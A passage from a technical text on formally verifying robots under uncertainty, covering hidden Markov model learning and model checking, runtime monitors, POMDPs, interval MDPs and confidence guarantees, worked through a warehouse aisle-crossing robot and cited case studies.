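No round can lower the likelihood of the recording, but the algorithm may settle on a *local maximum*, where no small change improves the fit although quite different tables would fit better. It can also get stuck without reaching any maximum. If the initial guess makes the two conditions of the aisle identical, the readings cannot separate them, and the algorithm ends with two copies of an average aisle, each producing "traffic" reports 30% of the time. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the tables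 with the highest likelihood. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime verification in uncertain environment based on probabilistic model learning*, found in their experiments that longer recordings gave more accurate models and that how closely the starting model resembled the true one affected the algorithm's efficiency.

Modellers must set the number of states before running Baum–Welch. Adding a state never worsens the best possible fit to the training recording, since the extra state could copy an existing one. Modellers therefore compare models on recordings held out of training, or subtract a penalty from the fit score for each additional parameter. Both methods favour models that predict observations well, but the number of states in such a model may differ from the number of conditions that matter for safety.

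A learned state need not correspond to any real condition either. The algorithm does not label its two states "quiet" and "busy", and swapping them leaves the likelihood unchanged. Suppose the sensor's lens stays dirty for hours at a time and the dirt produces false reports. A two-state model may then fit the recording best if its states represent a clean lens and a dirty lens, with traffic treated as noise. The conflict probabilities of 0.001 and 0.02 do not come from the sensor's reports, so the designer has to assign them to the learned states. This would be dangerous for the robot, because the designer could assign them to clean and dirty lenses instead of quiet and busy traffic.

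### Model checking an HMM

Zhang and colleagues devised a logic called POCTL* for expressing questions about how a hidden Markov model will behave. It extends an existing logic for Markov chains so that formulas can refer to observations as well as states. The main addition is an operator X with an observation attached. The formula X_clear φ holds for a run if its current observation is "clear" and φ holds from the next step on.

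A formula can then bound the probability of a pattern. For example, P≥0.5 [X_clear X_clear true] requires that the next two readings are both "clear" with probability at least 0.5. This probability is 0.756 if the aisle is quiet at the first reading and 0.126 if it is busy. An observer who does not know whether the aisle is quiet or busy weights the two probabilities by the belief. The initial belief gives 2/3 × 0.756 + 1/3 × 0.126 = 0.546, so the formula holds. This matches the product of the *K* values from the forward algorithm.

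When a probability bound is nested inside a longer formula, the logic evaluates it as if the current state were known. A designer can therefore ask what follows from the robot's current belief, but cannot directly write "the robot's belief that the aisle is busy never exceeds 2/19 when it crosses".

Zhang and colleagues give two algorithms. The first translates the formula into an automaton and combines it with the HMM, much as a model checker does for an MDP. The combined model grows linearly with the size of the HMM but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The second algorithm turns the HMM into an ordinary Markov chain by making each observation part of the state. The aisle becomes a chain with four states: quiet and clear, quiet and traffic, busy and clear, busy and traffic. The probability of moving from "quiet and clear" to "busy and clear" is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The observation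 in X_clear becomes an ordinary label, and existing methods for Markov chains apply. This algorithm's complexity is only singly exponential in the length of the formula, but the chain can be very large if there are many possible observations.

This conversion works because nobody acts on the observations in an HMM. The aisle's hidden condition changes the same way whatever an observer believes about it, so the verifier can compute with the hidden states as if they were visible.

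### A robot that hands over an object

Hernández, Eder and colleagues (2015) implemented the Markov-chain method in *Marimba*, which they believed was the first tool for the logic. They applied it to Bert2, a humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that hands objects to people. The robot has to let go once the person has taken hold, and it uses an HMM to decide when that has happened. The model has four hidden states: the robot is not holding the object, the robot is picking it up, the robot is holding it out, and the user is grabbing it.

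The observations were pairs of electric currents from the motors at the base of the robot's index and middle fingers. There were 56,404 possible pairs, too many for the tool to handle in practice. Hernández and colleagues grouped them into 13 regions, which reduced the observation matrix from 225,616 entries to 52. They chose starting tables that favoured the expected order of events, then trained them on observations from 50 handovers using the same method as Baum–Welch.

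They then checked three properties of the trained model:

- Starting from "user grab", the model produces a certain pattern of four observations with probability above 0.88. The computed value was 0.892.
- Starting from "robot hold", the robot keeps holding until the user grabs the object and then releases it, with probability at least 0.9. The property held.
- The robot moves from "robot hold" directly to a state other than "user grab" with probability below 0.05. This held as well.

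The first check took about 29 seconds and the others about 0.06 seconds each. Hernández and colleagues conclude that the results give confidence that Bert2 performs the handover reliably.

That conclusion depends on the learned states meaning what their names suggest. The hand-set starting tables make this more likely than a random start would, but Baum–Welch can still change what the states mean. Hernández and colleagues report no comparison between the computed probabilities and a further set of handovers. The release property also has no time limit, so a robot could satisfy it even if it kept holding the object for a minute after the user grabbed it. The logic allows time limits, and a designer who cared about the user's comfort would want one.

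### Warnings during operation

While the system is running, a *runtime monitor* can also use an HMM to predict what will probably happen next and warn of a likely violation before it occurs. Zhou and colleagues built such monitors for drones whose source code and design models are unavailable.

They extract the events that matter to the property from the drone's logs and join the recorded flights into one long sequence. They add artificial start and end markers to keep the algorithm from learning false transitions from the end of one flight to the start of the next. They use the Baum–Welch algorithm to learn an HMM from this sequence, then treat its transition matrix as an ordinary Markov chain and combine that chain with an automaton for the property.

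The combined model has some groups of states that the drone cannot leave once it has entered them. If the property holds for every run that stays in such a group, its states get probability 1, and if the property fails there, they get 0. The probabilities for the remaining states are found by solving a set of linear equations. All the probabilities are computed and stored before the flight. During the flight, the monitor only follows the events from state to state, looks up the current state's probability and raises an alarm if it falls below a chosen threshold.

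In one example, Zhou and colleagues used the drone platform ArduPilot to simulate 10,000 flights between two points. Each learned state produced its own event at least 97% of the time, so the events left little about the state hidden, and dropping the observation matrix made little difference. The aisle's sensor, however, misses traffic 30% of the time. Dropping the matrix there would mean treating a "clear" reading as a quiet aisle and losing the benefit of combining readings.

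The conversion also rounded the transition probabilities to two decimals. Many of the learned entries were around 0.001 or 0.002 and became zero, which left two states with no way out. These small entries may have been residue from the starting guess or traces of rare events, and rounding removes both. For a robot whose limit is 0.003, rounding could remove the events that the monitor is supposed to catch.

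The main test used a drone on a reconnaissance mission. The property required that the drone receive no abnormal instruction before its critical task ends, and that once it is not carrying out the task, it never start it. At the start, the monitor computed a 72.59% probability that the property would hold. It held in 140 of 200 test runs, or 70%, with each run lasting 1,000 steps. Chance could easily explain the difference in a sample of that size, but the result is also consistent with any prediction from about 64% to 76%.

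For comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran a monitor with the three possible verdicts "true", "false" and "inconclusive" on the same runs. It reported the same 60 violations but remained inconclusive on the other 140, because without a model it could not rule out a later violation. The probabilistic monitor assigned those runs a probability of 1. Zhou and colleagues do not report how long before each violation the probability dropped, which is what an operator would most want to know. They tested the method on a simulation platform, so the matching percentages do not show how well the model would describe a real drone.

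Some monitors do not keep the full belief. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) describes a tool called Prevent, which also learns an HMM from recordings but estimates only the most likely sequence of states. For the aisle, this estimate would be a poor basis for a decision. After one "clear" reading the aisle is most likely quiet, but the conflict probability of 0.0037 is still high enough that the robot should wait.

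### When the environment also makes choices

An HMM needs a probability for everything that happens, but sometimes the modeller has none to give. Junges and colleagues describe an aircraft coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The modeller has error rates for the aircraft's perception system but may lack the data to estimate how likely the driver is to cross. Junges and colleagues therefore treat the driver's decisions as choices without assigned probabilities, which makes the environment an MDP of which the monitor receives only noisy observations.

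The monitor then has to find the highest risk that any pattern of choices could produce, given the observations. For each pattern, it adds up the dangers of the hidden states, weighting each by the probability of being in that state, and it takes the largest total.

In the aisle example, suppose a dispatcher can raise the chance of a quiet aisle turning busy from 0.1 to 0.3 in any minute, and nobody knows when this happens. After two "clear" readings, the belief that the aisle is busy is 1/13 if traffic was normal and about 0.165 if the dispatcher raised the chance. Any value in between is also possible, so the conflict probability could be anything from 0.0025 to 0.0041, and a cautious robot has to wait. It would wait forever, because further "clear" readings never bring the upper end of that range below the limit.

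With two hidden states, the possible beliefs form an interval, and the monitor only needs to store its two endpoints. With more states, they form a many-sided shape, and the monitor has to store every corner. Junges and colleagues constructed a family of models with 2*n* + 1 states in which the number of corners reaches 2^*n* after only three observations. For *n* = 20, the model has 41 states and the shape has more than a million corners.

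Dropping corners that currently look harmless is unsafe, because a later observation may make one of them the most dangerous. Dropping small probabilities from a belief is also unsafe, because the resulting error in the risk estimate can be arbitrarily large. In one of the paper's examples, a monitor that rounds a probability of 1/4 down to 0 would then assign the next observation a probability of 0.

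One algorithm computes the risk for the observed sequence directly. It makes a copy of the model for each time step and sends every run that does not match an observation back to the start. Only runs that match all the observations can reach the end, so the highest probability of reaching danger at the end equals the risk for the observed sequence. An ordinary model checker can compute this probability in polynomial time, although the copied model grows with each observation.

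In their experiments, the theory did not fully predict which method would work better. They ran 50 random sequences of up to 500 observations on each model and allowed one second per observation. On an airport model with about 20,000 states and a sensor whose own condition changes at random, belief tracking failed on all 50 sequences, while the copying method completed all of them. On a model of two robots avoiding each other, with about 377,000 states, belief tracking completed all 50 and copying with an exact solver completed 45. The performance of belief tracking depended on how many hidden states remained possible after a given sequence, not on the total number of states.

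### Monitors with a proof of their own

A designer may want proof that a monitor raises the right alarms, and the monitor may have to run on a processor too small for much probability arithmetic. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) addresses both concerns. Its monitors are finite automata, which update their state with each observation and compute no beliefs. Such a monitor is correct if, for observation sequences up to a fixed length, it raises an alarm on every unsafe sequence and on no safe one.

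The rule of two or three "clear" readings is a monitor of this kind. It never permits a crossing whose conflict probability exceeds 0.003. It is slightly too cautious if the robot has watched a quiet aisle for a long time and then gets a single "traffic" reading. Two further "clear" readings would reduce the risk to 0.00297, but the rule requires three. Van der Maas and Junges allow for such cases with two thresholds. If the designer accepts either verdict for risks between 0.0029 and 0.003, the rule is correct for every possible history.

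One misclassified sequence is enough to show that a monitor is wrong, and it is easy to confirm once found, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking correctness is coNP-complete in general, so an algorithm that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. They turn the search for a misclassified sequence into a planning problem, in which a planner picks the next observation at each step. The planner must make the same pick in all hidden states, so that its picks form a single sequence. If no plan produces a missed or false alarm, the monitor is correct.

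A standard algorithm for learning automata builds the monitor. The learner selects sequences to be labeled safe or unsafe, and the forward algorithm can supply the labels. Once the learner has a candidate monitor, the verifier either approves it or returns a misclassified sequence, which the learner uses to continue.

Their tool proved monitors correct on as many as 10²² sequences. Its running time depends more on the structure of the problem than on the number of sequences. For a three-state model of a car on an icy road, checking sequences of up to 10 observations took at most a second, but checking sequences of up to 25 took about 21 minutes.

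Van der Maas and Junges also compared the tool with a learner that tests each candidate on up to 100,000 random sequences instead of verifying it. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the monitors learned that way missed alarms. Random testing is likely to overlook rare unsafe sequences, which may be the important ones in safety work. If the HMM's tables were learned with Baum–Welch, even a verified monitor inherits any mistakes in them.

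### Choosing actions under partial observation

A monitor only issues warnings, but the aisle robot has to choose between waiting and crossing, so its problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). One can rewrite a POMDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so value iteration over a finite list of states no longer applies directly. That method solved the robot's problem when it could see the aisle.

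No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some strategy reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold when there is no time limit. The problem is *undecidable* even if the agent receives no observations, so that a strategy is just a fixed sequence of actions. A search through longer and longer time limits will eventually find such a strategy if one exists, but otherwise the search may go on forever, and no general test can determine when to stop.

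Several related questions remain computable. With a fixed time limit, there are finitely many histories to consider, though their number grows quickly. A robot that gets one of two readings each minute has about a million possible histories after 20 minutes. An algorithm can also decide whether some strategy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1, although its worst-case running time is exponential.

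A fixed controller with finite memory is much easier to check. The rule of two or three "clear" readings, combined with the aisle and the sensor, forms an ordinary finite Markov chain. Solving its equations gives the conflict probability of 0.0026 and the mean wait of 4.1 minutes. A tool can also search for the best controller with a given amount of memory. Van der Maas and Junges note that their planning problem is the same as finding a memoryless strategy for a POMDP. This problem is NP-hard, but PAYNT, the program they use, has heuristics that work well in many cases.

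A verifier can also compute bounds by assuming that the hidden state is visible. An agent that sees more can always do at least as well, so no robot with the imperfect sensor can achieve a conflict probability below the 0.001 of a robot with a perfect one. The same assumption helps when a property must hold under every strategy. Zhang and colleagues proposed extending their logic to models with choices, using strategies that may depend on the hidden states. A property that holds for all of those strategies also holds for every strategy that relies only on observations, although the check may reject some safe systems.

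The aisle's limit of 0.003 can be met, because one controller achieves 0.0026. A limit of 0.0005 could not be met even with a perfect sensor. Neither argument covers a limit of 0.0015, and a failed search for a controller would not prove that none exists. In this small model, the belief calculation does prove it, because the conflict probability cannot fall below 0.0019 after any sequence of readings. No general method can guarantee such a proof for larger models.

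## The case for a set of models

The robot that crosses after two "clear" readings on arrival passes its test, with a conflict probability of 0.0025 against a limit of 0.003. This result assumes that the conflict probability in a busy aisle is exactly 0.02. Suppose that figure comes from a record of 500 busy crossings with 10 conflicts. If the true probability were 0.03, 500 busy crossings would still produce 10 or fewer conflicts more than one time in ten. With a probability of 0.03 in a busy aisle, the robot would fail the test because its own conflict probability would be 0.0032.

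Every estimated probability carries some error of this kind. Zhao, Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues object to verification with single estimates for this reason in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023). Nobody knows the size of the errors, and the calculation can amplify them because a Markov model's results are often nonlinear in its parameters. Researchers who share this concern require the property to hold for every model that the data allow. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey by Marnix Suilen, Thom Badings, Eline Bovy, David Parker and Nils Jansen, explains the mathematics of such sets of models.

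### Interval MDPs and the robust equation

The most common set of models is the interval MDP, which gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) defines the admissible distributions for a state *s* and an action *a* as those whose probabilities add up to 1 and respect every bound. We call this set D(*s*, *a*).

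The verifier then imagines an adversary, usually called "nature", who picks the worst admissible distribution each time the robot acts. The best probability of reaching a goal that the robot can guarantee, *V*, satisfies the *robust equation*:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ min over μ in D(*s*, *a*) of Σ μ(*s*′) × *V*(*s*′) ]

The sum runs over the next states *s*′, and *V* is 1 in the goal states. *Robust value iteration* solves the equation round by round, as ordinary value iteration does. The resulting strategy reaches the goal with probability at least *V* in every model in the set.

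Each round needs the worst distribution for every state and action. Sorting the next states by value gives it in three steps:

1. Give every next state its lower bound.
2. Sort the next states by value, lowest first.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state up to its upper bound before moving on, until the total is 1.

Suppose a robot that crosses a busy aisle can also back out and wait again, and that waiting there has a value of 0.99:

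| Next state | Value | Range | Step 1 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Backed out | 0.99 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Across | 1 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

After step 1, a probability of 0.14 remains. Of this, 0.03 goes to conflict, 0.10 to backing out, and 0.01 to a safe crossing. The guaranteed value of crossing is 0.15 × 0.99 + 0.81 = 0.9585. No admissible distribution gives a lower value, because any further change would move probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

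The admissible distributions form a polytope, and the worst one is always at a corner. Sorting finds it without checking every corner, which saves a great deal of work. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* gives a formula for the number of corners in one family of examples. With 21 next states, each with a probability between 1/22 and 3/22, there are almost 3.9 million corners, but the three steps only require sorting 21 numbers.

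### From counts to ranges

The ranges usually come from counts. The *Clopper–Pearson* interval, often called "exact", includes every probability that makes the observed count reasonably likely. For 10 conflicts in 500 crossings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0096 to 0.0365. If the true probability were at the lower end, 10 or more conflicts would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 10 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

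After two "clear" readings, the aisle is busy with probability 1/13. If *q* is the conflict probability in a busy aisle and the other numbers stay fixed, the crossing causes a conflict with probability 12/13 × 0.001 + 1/13 × *q*. At the upper end of the range for *q*, this probability is about 0.0037, so the robot fails the test it passed with the point estimate.

A looser statistical bound raises the worst case. *Hoeffding's inequality* puts the true probability within √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 500)), or about 0.061, of the estimate. The upper end becomes 0.081 and the worst case about 0.0071. Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of crossings, so it is no narrower for rare events, even though their counts vary less than those of common ones. The crossing meets its limit if *q* is at most 0.027. If conflicts continued at a rate of 2%, the upper end of the exact range would fall below that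 value after about 2,100 busy crossings, and the upper end of Hoeffding's range after about 38,000.

The same range for *q* gives different verdicts for different robots:

| Robot | Conflict probability over the range | Verdict against 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the aisle perfectly and waits for quiet | 0.001 | meets the limit in every model |
| Crosses after two "clear" readings on arrival | 0.0017 to 0.0037 | depends on the model |
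| Crosses without looking | 0.0039 to 0.0128 | breaks the limit in every model |

The data are good enough to accept the first robot and reject the third. The second robot fails a robust test but may still be safe. The designer lacks evidence about one entry in the table and now knows to measure it.

A designer who cannot wait for more data can change the robot's rule. To stay within 0.003 even if *q* is 0.0365, the robot needs four "clear" readings in a row on arrival, or five in a row after any "traffic" reading. This raises its mean wait from 4.1 minutes to about 10.5. Some warehouse managers would rather pay to measure *q* more precisely than accept such a long wait.

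This calculation treats the other five entries in the table as exact. If all six are estimated from data, each range must be wider for all of them to hold at once. Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error equally among the estimated probabilities. For six entries and an overall confidence of 95%, each range needs a confidence of about 99.2%, which raises the upper end for *q* from 0.0365 to about 0.043.

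### What the guarantee promises

Papers on learned models often offer a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, define this as a guarantee that, with at least a chosen confidence, the reported value is within a chosen distance ε of the true value.

"Approximately" refers to ε. A tool with ε = 0.01 can satisfy its guarantee and still fail to distinguish a conflict probability of 0.001 from one of 0.004. "Probably" refers to the procedure that produced the ranges. If many teams each collect data and compute 95% ranges, at least 95% of the teams get ranges that contain the true values, but a team whose ranges are wrong can't discover this from the guarantee.

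The confidence level of a guarantee matters when the limit is small. Suppose a team reports with 95% confidence that the conflict probability is at most 0.003. The guarantee allows a 5% chance that the data are misleading, which is far larger than 0.003, and in that case it puts no limit on conflicts. Schnitzer and colleagues use 99.9% confidence in their experiments, which is more sensible for safety but requires more data. The guarantee also assumes that the samples are independent and that the process does not drift during sampling.

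The standard ranges also require someone to fix the number of samples in advance. A manager might instead recompute the 95% range after every week of crossings and approve the robot the first time it passes. Each range alone has a 5% chance of error, but every recomputation is another opportunity for the robot to pass by chance. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier algorithms that learn interval MDPs by repeatedly sampling, computing ranges and solving. They prove that, for the usual kinds of range and some true probabilities, someone who keeps checking forever will, with probability 1, eventually get a range that excludes the true value.

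One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. If check *i* gets a share of 6/(π²*i*²), the first check gets 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the shares add up to 100%. This is valid but wasteful, because it treats each check as a new experiment even though the checks share most of their data.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of ranges that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value, however long the series continues. One way to construct it is to imagine, for each candidate value of *q*, a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on every crossing at odds that would be fair if *q* were the true conflict probability. After each crossing, the gambler's money is multiplied by the probability the gambler gave to the outcome, divided by its probability under *q*. If *q* is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding more than 20 coins.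 The statistician therefore rules out any *q* whose gambler has held more than 20 coins, and the remaining values form the range.

If the gambler begins with no preference among conflict rates and learns from each crossing, 10 conflicts in 500 crossings give a range of about 0.0046 to 0.053. This is nearly twice as wide as the exact range, and it raises the robot's worst case to 0.0050. At a steady conflict rate of 2%, the robot would pass after about 8,400 busy crossings instead of 2,100. In return, the manager can check after every crossing and stop at any time.

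When an algorithm chooses its own samples, the continuous ranges are useful because they show where more data would help. Kueffner and colleagues scored each method by the number of samples it needed relative to the best method on each benchmark. Their best method, which directly tests the average value of the next state rather than the individual probabilities, scored 1.3. The best method that kept the older cycle of separate steps, with the error properly divided, scored 5.9. The gain over the strongest older design is therefore about four or five times, while their headline figure of 50 times fewer samples comes from a comparison with their own reimplementation of a 2019 method.

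### Ranges that include zero

Suppose someone watches a busy aisle for 20 minutes and never sees it clear. The exact 95% confidence interval for the probability that it clears in a given minute is 0 to about 0.17. If the true probability is 0, the aisle stays busy forever, and a robot that waits for it to clear never gets across. The highest success probability that a robot with a perfect view of the aisle can guarantee is therefore 0.9635, which it achieves by crossing the busy aisle at once.

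If the observer had seen the aisle clear in 20 of 100 busy minutes, the range would be about 0.127 to 0.292. For any value in that range, waiting would again guarantee success with probability 0.999, and the mean wait at a busy aisle would be at most about 8 minutes. A lower bound of zero therefore weakens the guarantee more than the width of the range does.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* calls an interval MDP *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above 0. The probabilities in a stable model can vary within their intervals, but no possible transition can disappear. The question of whether a requirement can hold with probability exactly 0 or 1 therefore has the same answer as in an ordinary MDP, and finding the other probabilities reduces to computing the probability of reaching certain states. The paper's algorithms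 handled stable drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

In an unstable model, nature can remove transitions, so verification becomes a game. Some automata that track the requirement guess what will happen later, for example whether the robot has already had its last conflict. Certain guesses are harmless in an ordinary MDP because chance does not react to them. Since nature can react, an unstable model needs a stricter kind of automaton, whose guesses depend only on the past and work against any opponent.

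Engineers often avoid the problem by assuming they know which transitions are possible. As Schnitzer and colleagues explain, the verifier can then replace a lower bound of 0 with a very small number. In the aisle, a lower bound of one in a million restores the guarantee of 0.999. That bound also allows a mean wait of a million minutes, or almost two years, so the designer should also check the waiting time. A finite sample can give a PAC guarantee about eventually reaching a goal only if the engineers know which transitions are possible or how small the probability of a possible transition can be.

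### Learning during an underwater mission

Confidence ranges use only the recorded data, but engineers usually know something about a robot before its first mission. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge, called the *prior*, with observations. An ordinary Bayesian estimate needs one exact prior, which is hard to justify. Zhao, Calinescu and their colleagues compute the estimate for a set of priors and use the lowest and highest results as a range.

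The method treats events that happen regularly differently from events that happen at most once. A cleaning attempt may fail many times during a mission, so these failures are regular events. Let λ₀ be the failure rate that experts expect, and let *t*₀ be the number of minutes of observation that would carry the same weight as their opinion. After *n* failures in *t* minutes, the new estimate of the rate is (*t*₀ × λ₀ + *n*) / (*t*₀ + *t*). The experts give a range for each of λ₀ and *t*₀, and the method finds the smallest and largest estimates that these ranges allow.

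For example, suppose the experts expect 0.01 to 0.02 failures per minute and their opinion is given the same weight as 100 to 200 minutes of observation. If the robot fails 3 times in 200 minutes, the range becomes 0.0125 to 0.0175. If it fails 6 times, the range becomes 0.020 to 0.027, which is wider because the observed rate of 0.03 is outside the experts' range. The observed rate is also outside the new range, so confident experts who are wrong can keep the range away from the true rate for some time.

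The probability of catastrophic failure has to be estimated another way, because a robot usually has no such failures on record, and if one happens, engineers redesign the robot and the old data no longer apply. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that requires only an assessor's confidence θ, such as 90%, that catastrophic failure is impossible in a given state. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that confidence, and the method uses the one that gives the highest failure probability after *n* safe passages through the state. The resulting estimate is at most (1 − θ) / (θ × (*n* + 1)) × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1))^*n*.

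After 500 safe passages, the bound is about 0.00008 with θ = 0.9 and about 0.0007, nine times higher, with θ = 0.5. The method uses cautious assumptions for everything the assessor does not specify, but its result depends on the assessor's value for θ.

The 2018 team applied both methods to an underwater vehicle that searches for a panel and turns its valves. Their Markov chain has six states in three layers: normal operation, unsafe conditions such as muddy water, and failures. Before the mission, a model checker derives a formula for each result in terms of the unknown probabilities. The vehicle then only has to insert the latest ranges into the formulas, which saves time and power.

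The abstract mentions data from a real deployment, but the experiments simulated all 50 missions, with parameter values based on a European project called PANDORA. After 49 missions, the model gave these ranges for the next one:

| Outcome of the next mission | Range |
|---|---|
| The vehicle completes the mission | 0.857 to 0.961 |
| A catastrophic failure occurs | 0.00080 to 0.00155 |

During the fiftieth mission, the ranges for both outcomes widened at first, because a few early observations differed from the priors by chance, then narrowed as more data arrived. Zhao and Robu's team suggest using such widening as an alarm, but they report no experiment on it. For example, if a sensor fails to detect muddy water, the vehicle keeps searching without finding either the panel or any sign of poor visibility, and several ranges widen at once.

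The missions were simulated, so the true probabilities were known. For one rare transition, the true value was 0.001, but the range after 49 missions was 0.0014 to 0.0032. The range can miss the true value because the method's theorems bound only the estimate across all permitted priors. Unlike a confidence interval, these Bayesian ranges have no guaranteed rate of containing the true value.

The 2023 framework extends the approach to *continuous-time* Markov chains, which use rates instead of probabilities per step. An event with rate λ happens within time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*). For one-off events, an assessor divides the possible rates into bands and states how likely each band is. The method gives a lower bound as well as an upper one, so it also covers desirable one-off events, such as completing a difficult task.

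Even a very long record without damage cannot lower the upper bound below a floor that depends on the assessor's bands. If the assessor assigns 88% probability to rates below 10⁻⁸ and 10% to rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the floor is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

In the simulated mission for this framework, a vehicle inspects the six chains that hold a floating wind turbine in place. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail, or damage the chain or the vehicle. The vehicle should clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and its expected energy use within the energy left.

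Before each attempt, the vehicle checks every plan that includes cleaning the current chain. At the third chain, all eight such plans met the requirements, so the vehicle chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The first attempt failed. The vehicle added the failure to its data and subtracted the energy it had used, which left seven acceptable plans. A second attempt also failed, leaving five. The third succeeded. By the time it was cleaning the last chain, the vehicle had cleaned three others, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

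The simulated run is a useful demonstration that a robot can update its ranges and change its plan during a mission, but one run cannot show whether the ranges led to better decisions than single estimates would have. The method also requires the vehicle's state to be known. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their estimators with hidden Markov models when it is not, but they knew of no verification tools for continuous-time hidden Markov models.

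### Continuous motion

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a verifier usually divides them into cells, like the bands of distance in the taxiway model. A robot at the front of a cell is more likely to reach the next cell than one at the back, and an interval MDP can cover both cases with a range of probabilities instead of treating them alike. The range then includes uncertainty about both the robot's place in the cell and the motion itself.

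Badings and colleagues built such models for systems with known linear motion and noise of unknown distribution. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, also allow the motion to be unknown and nonlinear. Their method needs noisy records of each state, the control input and the next state, and an upper bound on the system's *Lipschitz constant*. This constant limits how much the results from two nearby starting points can differ, relative to the distance between those points.

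Suppose any two points in a cell are at most 10 centimetres apart and the constant is 1.2. Two robots that start in the cell and meet the same disturbance then end up at most 12 centimetres apart. If a recorded run ends more than 12 centimetres inside another cell, a robot starting anywhere in the first cell would have ended there too, so the run counts towards the lower bound. A run that ends closer to the edge counts only towards the upper bound. Smaller cells reduce the number of such runs but increase the number of states.

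*Gaussian-process regression* is another way to learn unknown motion. It fits a flexible curve to the data and gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every point. A verifier can turn the standard deviation into an error band around the predicted motion, then take the lowest and highest transition probabilities that the band and the cell allow. The standard deviation grows with distance from the recorded data, so these probability ranges are wider where the robot has seldom driven. They also depend on assumptions about how smooth the motion is, much as Nazeri's method depends on the Lipschitz constant. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this approach, *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, among several methods that build uncertain MDPs from data.

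State explosion is a problem here too. If four quantities describe the robot and each has 20 bands, there are 160,000 possible next cells from every cell. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reduces the problem by estimating each quantity separately, which needs only 80 probabilities per cell. On its benchmarks, the guaranteed probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with a leading method that estimates the joint probabilities, and the model needed up to 23 times less memory. The method assumes that, given the present state and action, the next values of the quantities are independent. A gust that pushes a drone north and east at the same time would violate this assumption.

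### Are worst cases too cautious?

Critics of worst-case analysis can object that nothing in the warehouse makes every uncertain number take its most harmful value. The robust equation even allows the same physical quantity to have different values in different places. In a building with ten similar aisles and the same forklift drivers, for example, it may use a separate conflict rate for each aisle. Mathematicians call this independence *rectangularity*. It allows the three-step sorting method to treat each state and action separately, but it also adds implausible models to the set.

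Supporters of robust verification reply that engineers can collect more data or make fuller use of the data they have. If each of the ten aisles has a record of 10 conflicts in 500 busy crossings, the robot fails the robust test in every aisle. But if the aisles share one conflict rate, the records combine into 100 conflicts in 5,000 crossings. The upper end of the range for that rate then falls from 0.0365 to about 0.0243, and the robot passes in every aisle with a worst case of 0.0028.

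Schnitzer and colleagues extend this idea to probabilities that are related but not equal. One of their examples is a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command gets through is *v*₁ × θ₁ + *v*₂ × θ₂. The engineers know the weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ for every position, but not the channels' reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. Only pairs of reliabilities that fit the probability range at every position remain possible. Data from one position can therefore narrow the range at another that the rover has never visited.

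They compared both approaches on the same 100,000 simulated runs per model, at a confidence of 99.9%. The figures below are bounds on how well the truly best strategy performs. The ranges in the middle column already pool transitions with identical formulas:

| Benchmark | Separate ranges | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, largest version (probability) | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
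| Mars rover, smallest version (probability) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Betting game, smallest version (expected total) | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

For the rover, separate ranges guarantee nothing, while the shared parameters determine the probability to within 0.03. Much of the caution that critics complain about therefore comes from ignoring known relations between the numbers. Some caution remains because finding the best strategy for a fully linked set of models is NP-hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues use larger sets that are easier to solve. The sets used for the right-hand column took about as long to solve as separate ranges in these three cases, but a tighter version timed out on the rover after two hours.

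The narrower ranges can be relied on only if the formula that links the probabilities is correct. The method includes a partial check on the formula. If no values of the shared parameters fit all the ranges, either the data are unusually misleading or the formula is wrong. At 99.9% confidence, a correct formula leads to this contradiction at most one time in a thousand.

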